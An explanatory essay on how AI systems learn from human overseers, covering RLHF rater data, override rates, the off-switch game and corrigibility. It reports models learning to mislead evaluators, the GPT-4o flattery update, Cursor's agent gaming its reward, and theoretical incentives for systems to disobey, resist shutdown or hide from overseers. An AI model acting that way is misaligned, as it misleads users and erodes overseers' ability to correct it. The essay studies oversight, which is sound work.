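To study this relationship in practice, researchers had 1,408 people solve puzzles. Each puzzle offered 18 items with different weights and values, and participants had three minutes to choose the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers could compute the best solution exactly and score every answer as a percentage of it. Some people worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose quality ranged from 72 to 92 per cent.

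People working alone reached 90.9 per cent. With the worst model, whose suggestions reached 72 per cent, they reached 89.4 per cent. With the best model they reached 92.6 per cent, which was not significantly better than the model's own 92. In this task, a company that started with the worst model and kept retraining it on people's assisted answers would therefore move from 72 to about 89 per cent in one step and end up at around 92.

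People could have done better still, because they sometimes submitted their own solution when it was worse than the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. The better the model was, the more often answers that differed from its solution were worse. Bonuses for good performance made no difference, though Sühr and colleagues tested them only on people who worked without a model.

The researchers estimated the effect of repeated retraining without carrying it out. They trained their six models on correct solutions, not on participants' answers. A model trained on people's answers might make different mistakes, including ones that people find harder to spot. Each participant also saw only one model for ten puzzles, so the researchers had to assume that people would check as carefully in the tenth round of retraining as in the first.

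A small calculation shows what happens if they don't. Let e, d and f have the same meanings as in the formula for the override rate (the shares of wrong proposals, of errors caught and of correct figures wrongly changed). If each new version reproduces the clerks' settlements exactly, its error rate will be

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f,

which stops changing when e = f / (d + f). If the clerks catch 60 per cent of errors and spoil 1 per cent of correct figures, the software settles at an error rate of 1.6 per cent. If they then catch only 10 per cent but still spoil 1 per cent, it settles at 9.1 per cent. Software that had already reached 1.6 per cent would get worse with each update.

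But clerks who check less may also make fewer mistaken overrides. If d and f both fall to a sixth of their old values, the software still settles at 1.6 per cent and just takes longer to get there. Less checking by itself would then do no lasting harm as long as the claims stayed the same, though new kinds of error would survive for longer. The harm comes when people lose the ability to tell right figures from wrong ones. (Real models don't copy every settlement exactly. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out in training, while mistakes that clerks make consistently do not.)

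### Cases the model would otherwise never see

A mistaken override produces a wrong label, but it can also be useful where only some decisions lead to a known outcome, as at the child-abuse hotline. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a lender that follows its model can end up with training data that contain only approved applicants. If the model wrongly turns down everyone who has recently changed jobs, and the lender never overrides it, the lender will have no later data that could reveal the error.

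Adam and colleagues describe an extreme case from Ensign and colleagues' (2018) research on policing. If a city assigns officers to each area in proportion to the crime they find there, and more officers find more crime, then in theory all the officers eventually go to the area that started with a slightly higher crime rate, and the city stops collecting the data from other areas that could show its mistake.

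In *Error in the Loop*, Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025) argue that human overrides can break such a pattern even if most of them are wrong. Suppose a loan officer approves 100 applicants whom the model would have refused, and 30 of them fail to repay. The bank may lose money on the group, but it now has 70 examples of people who repaid contrary to the model's prediction, and it can look for what they have in common.

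When an officer refuses somebody the model would have approved, the data loses a case, because nobody will learn whether that person would have repaid. Approving somebody the model would have refused doesn't cause this loss, so Copus and colleagues propose that people should be able to override refusals but not approvals. They think this is politically realistic because the public most wants human review when an algorithm has denied somebody a benefit.

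In simulations using data on parole, credit and law school admission, overrides of the algorithm's refusals significantly improved the predictive value of the new data in all three cases. Real loan officers may choose different applicants than the simulations did. If they approve only people who resemble the model's usual successes, their overrides will add little new information. The bank could also get such data without relying on mistakes, by approving a small random sample of the people its model would refuse.

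The proposal also has a drawback. A rule against overriding approvals would prevent staff from stopping a release they could see was dangerous, and some people whom a parole board releases by mistake will commit crimes. The rule would also prevent staff from correcting a fault that made high-risk cases look safe, which is the kind of fault the child-abuse hotline workers were best at noticing.

The benefit exists only if a later outcome shows whether the decision was right. When a loan officer wrongly approves an applicant, the training label is whether the applicant repaid, not what the officer thought. When the claims clerk wrongly cuts a payment from £1,800 to £1,400, the label is £1,400, and usually nothing happens afterwards to show that £1,800 was right. Her mistake adds no new case, since the claim would have been in the data anyway, and it trains the software on the wrong sum. Wrongly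 refusing a claim as fraudulent also leaves a wrong label unless the customer appeals and wins. An insurer that wanted to learn from its clerks' mistakes would have to reinvestigate some of those claims.

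## How does the loop work in chatbots and coding agents trained on human feedback?

Claims settlements enter an insurer's training data as a by-product of the clerks' work. Companies that make chatbots have mostly paid people to compare answers, though some now also train on how ordinary users respond. In both cases developers train each version on people's reactions to an earlier one, so the result depends on whether people approve of answers because the answers are correct.

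### From comparisons to a trained model

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chatbots, describes the steps of RLHF in detail. A rater writes a prompt and reads two answers from different variants of the model. She picks the better one and rates it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The last option also covers being unsure.

Meta then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to reduce

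−log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer),

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, σ is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes much harder to change the scores.

In the third step, developers train the chatbot to write answers that score well. In one of Meta's methods, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and was then trained to produce more like the highest-scoring one. The reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, so no person has to read them, much as the Blocker replaced the human overseer in the Atari experiments. If raters unduly favor confident answers, the reward model can apply that bias to far more answers than the raters read.

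Raters then compare answers from the new model, and the cycle repeats. Fresh comparisons are necessary because the reward model has learned to judge only the old model's answers. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reward models trained on earlier batches correctly predicted 55 to 60 per cent of people's choices in later batches of one kind of chat data and 50 to 55 per cent in another. Guessing would get 50 per cent in both. Training on each new batch raised accuracy on that batch and barely reduced it on earlier ones.

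### How the comparisons change

The fullest published figures on successive rounds come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues describe training an early Anthropic assistant this way. They used their best model to collect new comparisons, added these to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant. To check that the new comparisons were better and not just more numerous, they trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, one using only the original comparisons and the other using a mixture that included later rounds. Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

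Raters' choices also became harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74 per cent of comparisons between early answers, 70 per cent of those between answers selected by an earlier reward model, and 67 per cent of those between answers from the newest assistants. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart.

RLHF also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which gives raters less to choose between. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting answers from several versions of the assistant at once. Meta took the two answers in each comparison from different model variants and varied the randomness used to generate them.

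Meta collected comparisons in 14 batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, or 1,418,091 in total. As the model improved, raters described more of their choices as negligible or unsure. The reward model's accuracy on helpfulness depended heavily on how clear the rater's preference was:

| How the rater described the chosen answer | Reward model agreed with the rater |
|---|---|
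| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Raters also agreed less often when two answers were similar. Similar pairs became more common, so overall agreement probably fell too, but *Llama 2* does not report it for each batch. The prompts were getting harder as well, which may account for some of the uncertainty.

Raters' judgements become less informative because the model has improved, even if the raters are as careful as before. The claims clerks' detection rate fell in the invented example for the same reason, once only subtle errors remained. But Meta's raters could say they were unsure. A clerk who can't tell whether £1,800 is right usually has to accept or change it, and the log won't record that she was unsure.

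Developers can discard doubtful comparisons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta later trained only on pairs in which the rater called one answer better or significantly better. This removes a lot of noise, but the model then learns only from differences people found obvious. If a wrong answer looks nearly as good as a right one, the comparison may never reach the training data.

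Repeated rounds of training can also undo earlier progress. Meta trained the third version of its chatbot only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem.

Bai and colleagues had a different problem, caused by what they asked raters to do. To explore the model's weaknesses in sensitive conversations, they had raters choose the *more* harmful of two answers. The comparisons therefore showed what to avoid but not what a very good answer looked like. Some of the resulting assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

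### Do raters become easier to please?

Reviewers of AI-written code approved more of it as they gained experience. The best long-run evidence on people who rate chatbots suggests the opposite trend. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time.

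For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1 per cent. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues also tracked individual voters by network address and found a rise among them, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. People's preference between the two models did not change during 2024. The data contained no text, only labels for attributes such as subject and difficulty, so harder questions may account for part of the rise. However, the rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for these labels.

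They think people's standards rose because the models around them kept improving. Across the whole site, "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4 per cent of the total at the start to 20.6 per cent at the end, although the models had become much better. If operators behaved like this, the override rate could stay flat while the system improved, because they would start to reject work they used to accept.

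Arena visitors differ from operators in ways that probably matter. They come to the site to judge answers, they have no other work waiting, and they can reject both answers with one click. The study also measures dissatisfaction without recording which answers were correct, so a voter could become fussier about style and still miss a false claim. But the study is good evidence that exposure to AI doesn't by itself make people more accepting of its answers.

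A comparison between two outputs seems to keep its meaning over time, while a verdict on a single output does not. Acceptances, thumbs-up ratings and overrides are all verdicts on a single output, so a developer who pools several years of them as training data may be mixing judgements made to different standards.

### When approval and correctness come apart

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how RLHF affects people's ability to find errors. After training, their model's programs won more approval, but not many more of them were correct. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers about long passages, and ten students of computing or electronics to judge programs. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

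For the passages, each evaluator saw a question with two possible answers, the model's choice, and its argument for that choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's earlier judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
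|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy on the tasks barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators were still trying, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

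*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far the passage results apply to ordinary RLHF. They found that the original code cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score an argument on whether it sounded right but not on whether it was right. When they reran the original set-up, the model nearly always chose the same option, whatever the question.

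The researchers then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could fit them, and let it reason before answering. Training against the Arena reward model now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they went back to the shortened passages, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critique has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors would be harder to spot. The programming experiment also cut short about a third of its problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who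 say that many developers shorten inputs. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either.

Both sides' results fit the narrower conclusion that models learn to be right when they have the information they need and the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but learn to persuade when it can't. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that when they rewarded the model for correctness, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less. This matters for operators because a clerk who approves £1,800 without opening the photographs is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the passage.

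*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support for the original claim. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase. In a marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between paid raters and users, and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring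 the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought these ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, may have contributed, so the ratings were probably one cause among several.

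Users' approval affected the release decision as well as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Results on its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

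A developer who trains a model to win users' approval can't rely on that approval to tell whether the training did harm. The expert testers were useful because their judgement did not depend on the ratings. Users' feedback did help after the release, when OpenAI was monitoring reactions. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback, which did not capture how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

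The episode shows that one round of training on approval can shift a model in a direction its own developer considers harmful. Because it involved only one update, it can't show whether users grow more deferential from one version to the next.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured a similar effect under more controlled conditions. They trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages users would mark with a heart. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, and the rest counted as negative examples. They then trained three versions of the chatbot for helpfulness and safety, giving the predicted hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger weight.

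In a live test, users gave 9.7 per cent more hearts when the reward for hearts had a small weight and 28 per cent more when it had a larger one. The model's tone became more cheerful, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began closing its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart after one.

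### Training on accepted edits

Programmers' responses to a coding tool seem to be stronger evidence than heart reactions, because programmers have to work with the code they accept. But there are still several ways to improve the figures. Jackson and colleagues report that a new version of Cursor's Tab, trained on accepted and rejected suggestions, made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

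Multiplying the two changes gives 0.79 × 1.28, or about 1.01, so if people used the two versions equally, they accepted almost as many suggestions as before, or very slightly more. Nearly all the improvement in the acceptance rate came from suggestions that Tab no longer made. This helps programmers, who lose time to bad suggestions, and it is what the reward was meant to achieve. But someone who read only the acceptance rate might conclude that the tool had become much better at writing code.

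Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned a behavior that the company did not intend. The agent issues tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. The agent came to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

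In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer couldn't be penalized for bad code when it asked the user a question, so it began to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits. Clarifying an ambiguous request is often sensible, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer could do it. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

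In both cases the agent avoided bad marks without writing better code, just as the simulated lunar lander avoided interventions by staying away from the ground. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain when training uses real interactions, because people trying to get work done will not tolerate them, and each trick then shows the company a problem to fix. This is plausible for failures that users notice. The published results for Composer include a 2.28 per cent rise in edits that stay in the user's code and a 3.13 per cent fall in dissatisfied replies. An edit with a hidden security flaw would count as a success on both measures until somebody found the flaw.

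### Tired approval as a reward

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a feedback loop that combines these failures with operator fatigue. In their account, training on tired people's quick approvals makes an agent's output easier to skim, and people then check it even less.

Developers can cause this without wanting tired users, by measuring approval when they care about correct work that somebody has checked. The paper describes the human rater as a part of the reward system that the agent can exploit. It adds that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose plans or explanations that hide its failures there.

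This remains an argued mechanism. Mitchell and colleagues did not retrain an agent on tired people's approvals or follow users through successive versions.

In an invented example, an alert clerk approves 90 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of flawed ones, however they are written. A tired clerk ignores soundness and sends back plans she can't follow, so she approves 95 per cent of plans that are easy to skim and 70 per cent of dense ones. If a share t of the clerks are tired, making a plan sound raises its chance of approval by 60 × (1 − t) percentage points, and making it easy to skim raises it by 25 × t. When half the clerks are tired, soundness adds 30 points and easy reading adds 12.5. Easy reading adds more than soundness once more than about 71 per cent of the clerks are tired.

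If a tired clerk instead approves everything, her approvals dilute the data without pushing the agent towards any kind of plan. The loop therefore depends on people who still reject some plans, but for the wrong reasons. Researchers could measure whether tired operators do this.

Some steps of the loop have better evidence than others. Testers in Anthropic's permission experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, perhaps partly because they were tired. Some companies certainly train on approval. Cursor uses programmers' responses, and OpenAI has used people's ratings. The GPT-4o update and Meta's hearts show that such training can change a model's manner at the expense of its substance, but neither case involved tired overseers.

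The claim that people then check less closely has the least support. The students in Wen's study put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs and still missed more errors. Those programs were harder to read, so people may miss errors because the output is hard to check as well as because it discourages them from checking. Chatbot Arena's voters became stricter as models improved. Neither study covered people supervising an agent through a working day, the setting Mitchell and colleagues have in mind.

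To help test the argument, they suggest that a company could track signs of operator fatigue alongside the style of the agent's output, to see whether the output becomes more confident or easier to skim as people tire. To show that training caused such a pattern, the company would also need to compare agents trained on approvals from rested operators with agents trained on approvals from tired ones.

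### Reducing the dependence on operators

Many systems are less exposed to this loop because they are not trained mainly on operators' approval. Jackson and colleagues noted in 2025 that most other companies trained their models on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgements and released new versions only every few months. A paid rater is not trying to finish her own project while judging an answer, and a developer can give her instructions, extra time and a second opinion. Her judgements need not change if operators become complacent at work.

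Paid raters have weaknesses too. Wen's evaluators had a financial reason to be right but still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about the passages. Han and colleagues also object that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. A rater may not know that well-written code breaks a rule specific to one firm, while a programmer who works there would reject it. Replacing operators' feedback with paid raters' feedback therefore removes the operators' knowledge from the data along with their bad habits.

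Automated tests can replace human approval where someone can specify what a correct result does. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created tasks by removing a feature from a working program and asking the agent to rebuild it. The program's own tests determined the reward. Unlike human approval, test results aren't affected by fatigue or a confident tone. But Cursor reports that creating such tasks on a large scale also led to unexpected ways of earning the reward as the model became more capable. Wen and colleagues also used tests as the reward for programming, and the model learned to pass simple ones with incorrect programs. Tests help to the extent that they cover the errors that matter, and many decisions, such as how much to pay for a rusty wing, have no test.

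A model can also judge answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers using a model's judgements instead of people's, although human comparisons still taught it to be helpful. Models now supply much of the other training material. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, quotes the Llama 3 team as saying that "most of our training data is model-generated".

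Model-written feedback does not get worse over a long shift, but it may repeat older human errors if the judging model learned from people's preferences. Mitchell and colleagues also object that people are less able to correct a system through training when their feedback makes up less of the data. If an insurer let a second model grade its claims software, a careless clerk would do less harm to the next version, but the software would also be less likely to learn from a careful clerk who had noticed the old rust.

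## Does a system that learns from its operators stop obeying them?

An operator's corrections matter only if the system carries them out. The claims clerk may notice the old rust and cut the payment to £1,400, but the correction has no effect if the software still pays £1,800. Most claims software executes the clerk's decision, but systems that choose their own actions, such as robots and AI agents, might not. If such a system learns from overrides what its operator wants, it may come to predict her wishes better than her orders express them. Following a mistaken order would then serve her worse than ignoring it.

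### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is negative if the action would harm her. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act without consulting her, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields zero; or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, so both receive the same payoff.

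If she always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average weighted by the robot's probabilities, while acting at once is worth E[U]. Waiting is never worth less than acting at once, because she prevents only the bad outcomes.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and waiting yields 6. If the robot learns enough to raise the probability to 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9, so the advantage of waiting falls from 4 to 0.1.

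If the human makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, waiting yields 5.5 in the first case, still far better than 2. In the second case it yields 9.4, less than the robot would achieve for her by ignoring the switch. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting beats acting only if her error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, since the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor.

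The same reasoning applies to the claims office, using the earlier symbols e, d and f for the shares of wrong proposals, of errors caught and of correct figures spoiled. If a missed error costs as much as a spoiled figure, accepting the clerks' overrides is worthwhile only when

e × d > (1 − e) × f,

or in other words when good overrides outnumber mistaken ones. In the earlier example of three rounds of retraining, good overrides far outnumbered mistaken ones in the first round and barely did so in the second, but in the third there were only 56 good ones against about 98 mistaken ones. A system that followed this rule would stop accepting overrides in the third round. It would do so even if the clerks were checking as carefully as ever and the only change was that the software had improved.

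Operators give the system a reason to disobey when they overrule good decisions. A clerk who approves everything gives it no such reason, because waiting for her approval changes nothing.

The rule also depends on how accurately the system estimates its own errors. When a fault fed false data into the child-abuse hotline's risk score, the workers' overrides became more valuable than usual. A system that calculated its error rate from normal operation would have given those overrides too little weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn more generally that a system too confident in its own evaluations will be hard to correct.

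They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's probabilities for U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here, s measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and c is the chance that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her overrides were random. Learning reduces σ², which shrinks the first term.

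Developers could try to keep a robot obedient by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In the researchers' simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the results to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

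### When the operator and the system know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a system may do best not to ask its operator, even when the operator never makes a mistake.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

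| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user doesn't know which code she is approving. Her best policy is then to say yes only if she has the new system, which yields an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75, partly because she can now infer from being asked which code it is.

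Garber and colleagues proved that a system can always defer without making the outcome worse if the human has all the system's information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the human's information. There is no simple rule between these extremes, and giving the human more information can even make it best for the system to defer less.

Learning from overrides moves a system towards the second extreme, because each correction gives it some of the operator's knowledge. Once the claims software recognises old rust, the clerk's knowledge of rust is no longer a reason to wait for her. Her approval is still useful if she knows things that never reach the data, such as what the garage told her on the phone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the related point that a human and an AI system with identical preferences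 may still choose differently if their beliefs about the world differ.

### Obedience in a robot that learns from orders

The off-switch game covers one decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a series of decisions. At each step, a human orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as its speed and cost. Only the human knows the weights, but both want the total value to be high.

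The human sometimes gives a poor order. The chance that she orders a particular action is proportional to

exp(value of the action / β),

so good actions are likelier than bad ones and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. When β is close to zero she nearly always gives the best order, and when it is very large she orders at random. The robot uses her past orders to estimate the weights, then takes whichever action is best according to its estimate.

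Milli and colleagues define *obedience* as the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. In their simulations, with ten possible actions and ten features, obedience fell as the robot learned. They also proved that if the robot's estimate converges on the true weights, it eventually follows only optimal orders. For example, if 70 per cent of a person's orders are optimal, the robot's obedience settles at 70 per cent.

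This decline is good for the human as long as the robot's model is right. The robot ignores only the orders she would have regretted, so it gets better results for her than a robot that follows every order. The worse her orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from them. If she never gives a poor order, the best possible robot always obeys her. Disobedience in this model therefore requires both a robot that learns and an operator who makes mistakes.

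But the robot's model may be wrong. Suppose an AI agent books hire cars for the insurer's customers based only on price and distance. A clerk orders a more expensive car because the customer uses a wheelchair. The agent's model has no feature for accessibility, so the agent can only treat the order as a mistake, and it books the cheap car. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model is missing features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly.

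A robot whose model includes irrelevant features, such as the colour of the car, obeys more than it would with the correct model, presumably because a more flexible model can fit some preference to almost any order. The robot still eventually learns the true weights. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple.

Their results also favour estimating the weights by picking those that make the observed orders most likely. A robot that does this follows a first order whenever any other robot of this type would, and its actions don't change if the developers misjudge how error-prone the human is.

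This method lets the robot test its own model. The robot follows every order for a trial period (ten orders in the simulation) and calculates for each one whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. If its model has the right features, it should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it often finds that it would not have, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot with missing features did better with this test than without it, and a robot with the right features lost nothing in the long run.

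The model also assumes that each order is new evidence of what the human wants. This matters for systems that propose decisions, because a system that counted the clerk's unchecked approvals as evidence would become more confident without learning anything, and would start to disregard her orders too soon. If operators check less carefully, a system could therefore become less obedient.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, expect a similar decline when two robots learn from the same fallible human supervisor. They hypothesize that the robots will become surer of what she wants and eventually stop preferring to act under her supervision. They leave testing this to future work, and suggest that limiting how far the robots can move from their initial settings might prevent the decline.

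### The problem of fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in the off-switch game can learn about U only by letting the human decide. If it could learn in other ways, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then choose. The *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this limitation into a general objection.

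The objection concerns a system that defers to humans because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. Such a system would do even better by studying humans until it has learned what they know, and then it would have no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to avoid being shut down now, since it expects to pursue the goal better later.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, illustrates the problem with an AI that considers three goals equally likely: humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI infers that blue paperclips were wrong. Guessing between the other two would give it an even chance of being right, so by its own standard, letting humans take over is better than guessing if they would achieve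 more than half of what is possible. But it could do even better by resisting, finding out which of the two is right, and then making as many as it can. The humans wanted none of the three, so further learning only makes the AI surer of a wrong goal.

Designers can't easily keep a system obedient by making its goal impossible to learn. The system defers to humans because their choices reflect the goal, which also lets it learn the goal from those choices. If the choices didn't reflect the goal, the system would have no reason to defer.

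In replies included in the post, Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, argues that continuing to observe is an action, so the AI should announce it and let humans veto it unless the observation is certain to be harmless. He adds that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero, and that an AI whose goal was very slightly wrong would probably still do more for people than they could do for themselves.

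Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which may happen long before it is certain. He doubts that anyone can write a learning rule that would end up close enough to human values. An AI with a perfect rule would never need correction, but it still wouldn't be one that accepts it. If the rule contained a mistake, the AI would resist attempts to correct the mistake.

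According to the post, the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no later evidence would correct. Work by Milli and colleagues suggests that it could, at least on a small scale. The agent that books hire cars in effect assigns zero probability to accessibility mattering, because its designers left it out. The result wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, and an insurer can usually retrain such an agent from outside, whatever the agent has concluded.

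A system could also reduce overrides without disobeying any. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a capable system with a settled goal gains from being overridden less often, even if the goal is human welfare. That goal would stop the system from harming people, but not from influencing them or making itself indispensable so that they never use their veto. The incentive reverses if the system is truly uncertain about its goal. Clark presents this as an incentive, not a prediction about existing systems. But if he is right, testing whether a system follows orders could miss the problem, because the change would show up in the operators.

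Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more sceptical of arguments like these. Staying switched on might help a system achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to.

Other researchers try to build obedience in directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. The off-switch game applies only to a system that is already trying to serve the human, and the paper calls building such a system a difficult open problem.

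### Why the training method matters

A system can learn to avoid being switched off without reasoning about off switches. If interruptions lower its reward during training, some training methods, but not all, will favour behaviour that prevents interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong studied this in 2016 under the name safe interruptibility, which means that a system learns neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them.

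Whether a system learns to avoid being stopped can depend on how its learning method values future actions. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for crossing a yard and 8 for taking a longer route, but an operator stops it in the yard half the time, and then it earns nothing. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it, which in the yard is to keep going, so the yard is worth 10. The robot therefore continues to choose the yard and lets the operator stop it. Another method, Sarsa, normally uses the actions that actually happened, so the yard is worth only 5 and the robot learns to take the longer route.

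Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this into a model called the modified-action Markov decision process. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment carries out whatever action the system selects. In their model, a separate rule can replace that action, as an operator does when she takes over. They distinguish two ways a system might learn to get round the rule. It can move to situations where the rule constrains it less, for example by hiding from an overseer, or it can change how its behaviour looks so that the overseer has no reason to intervene.

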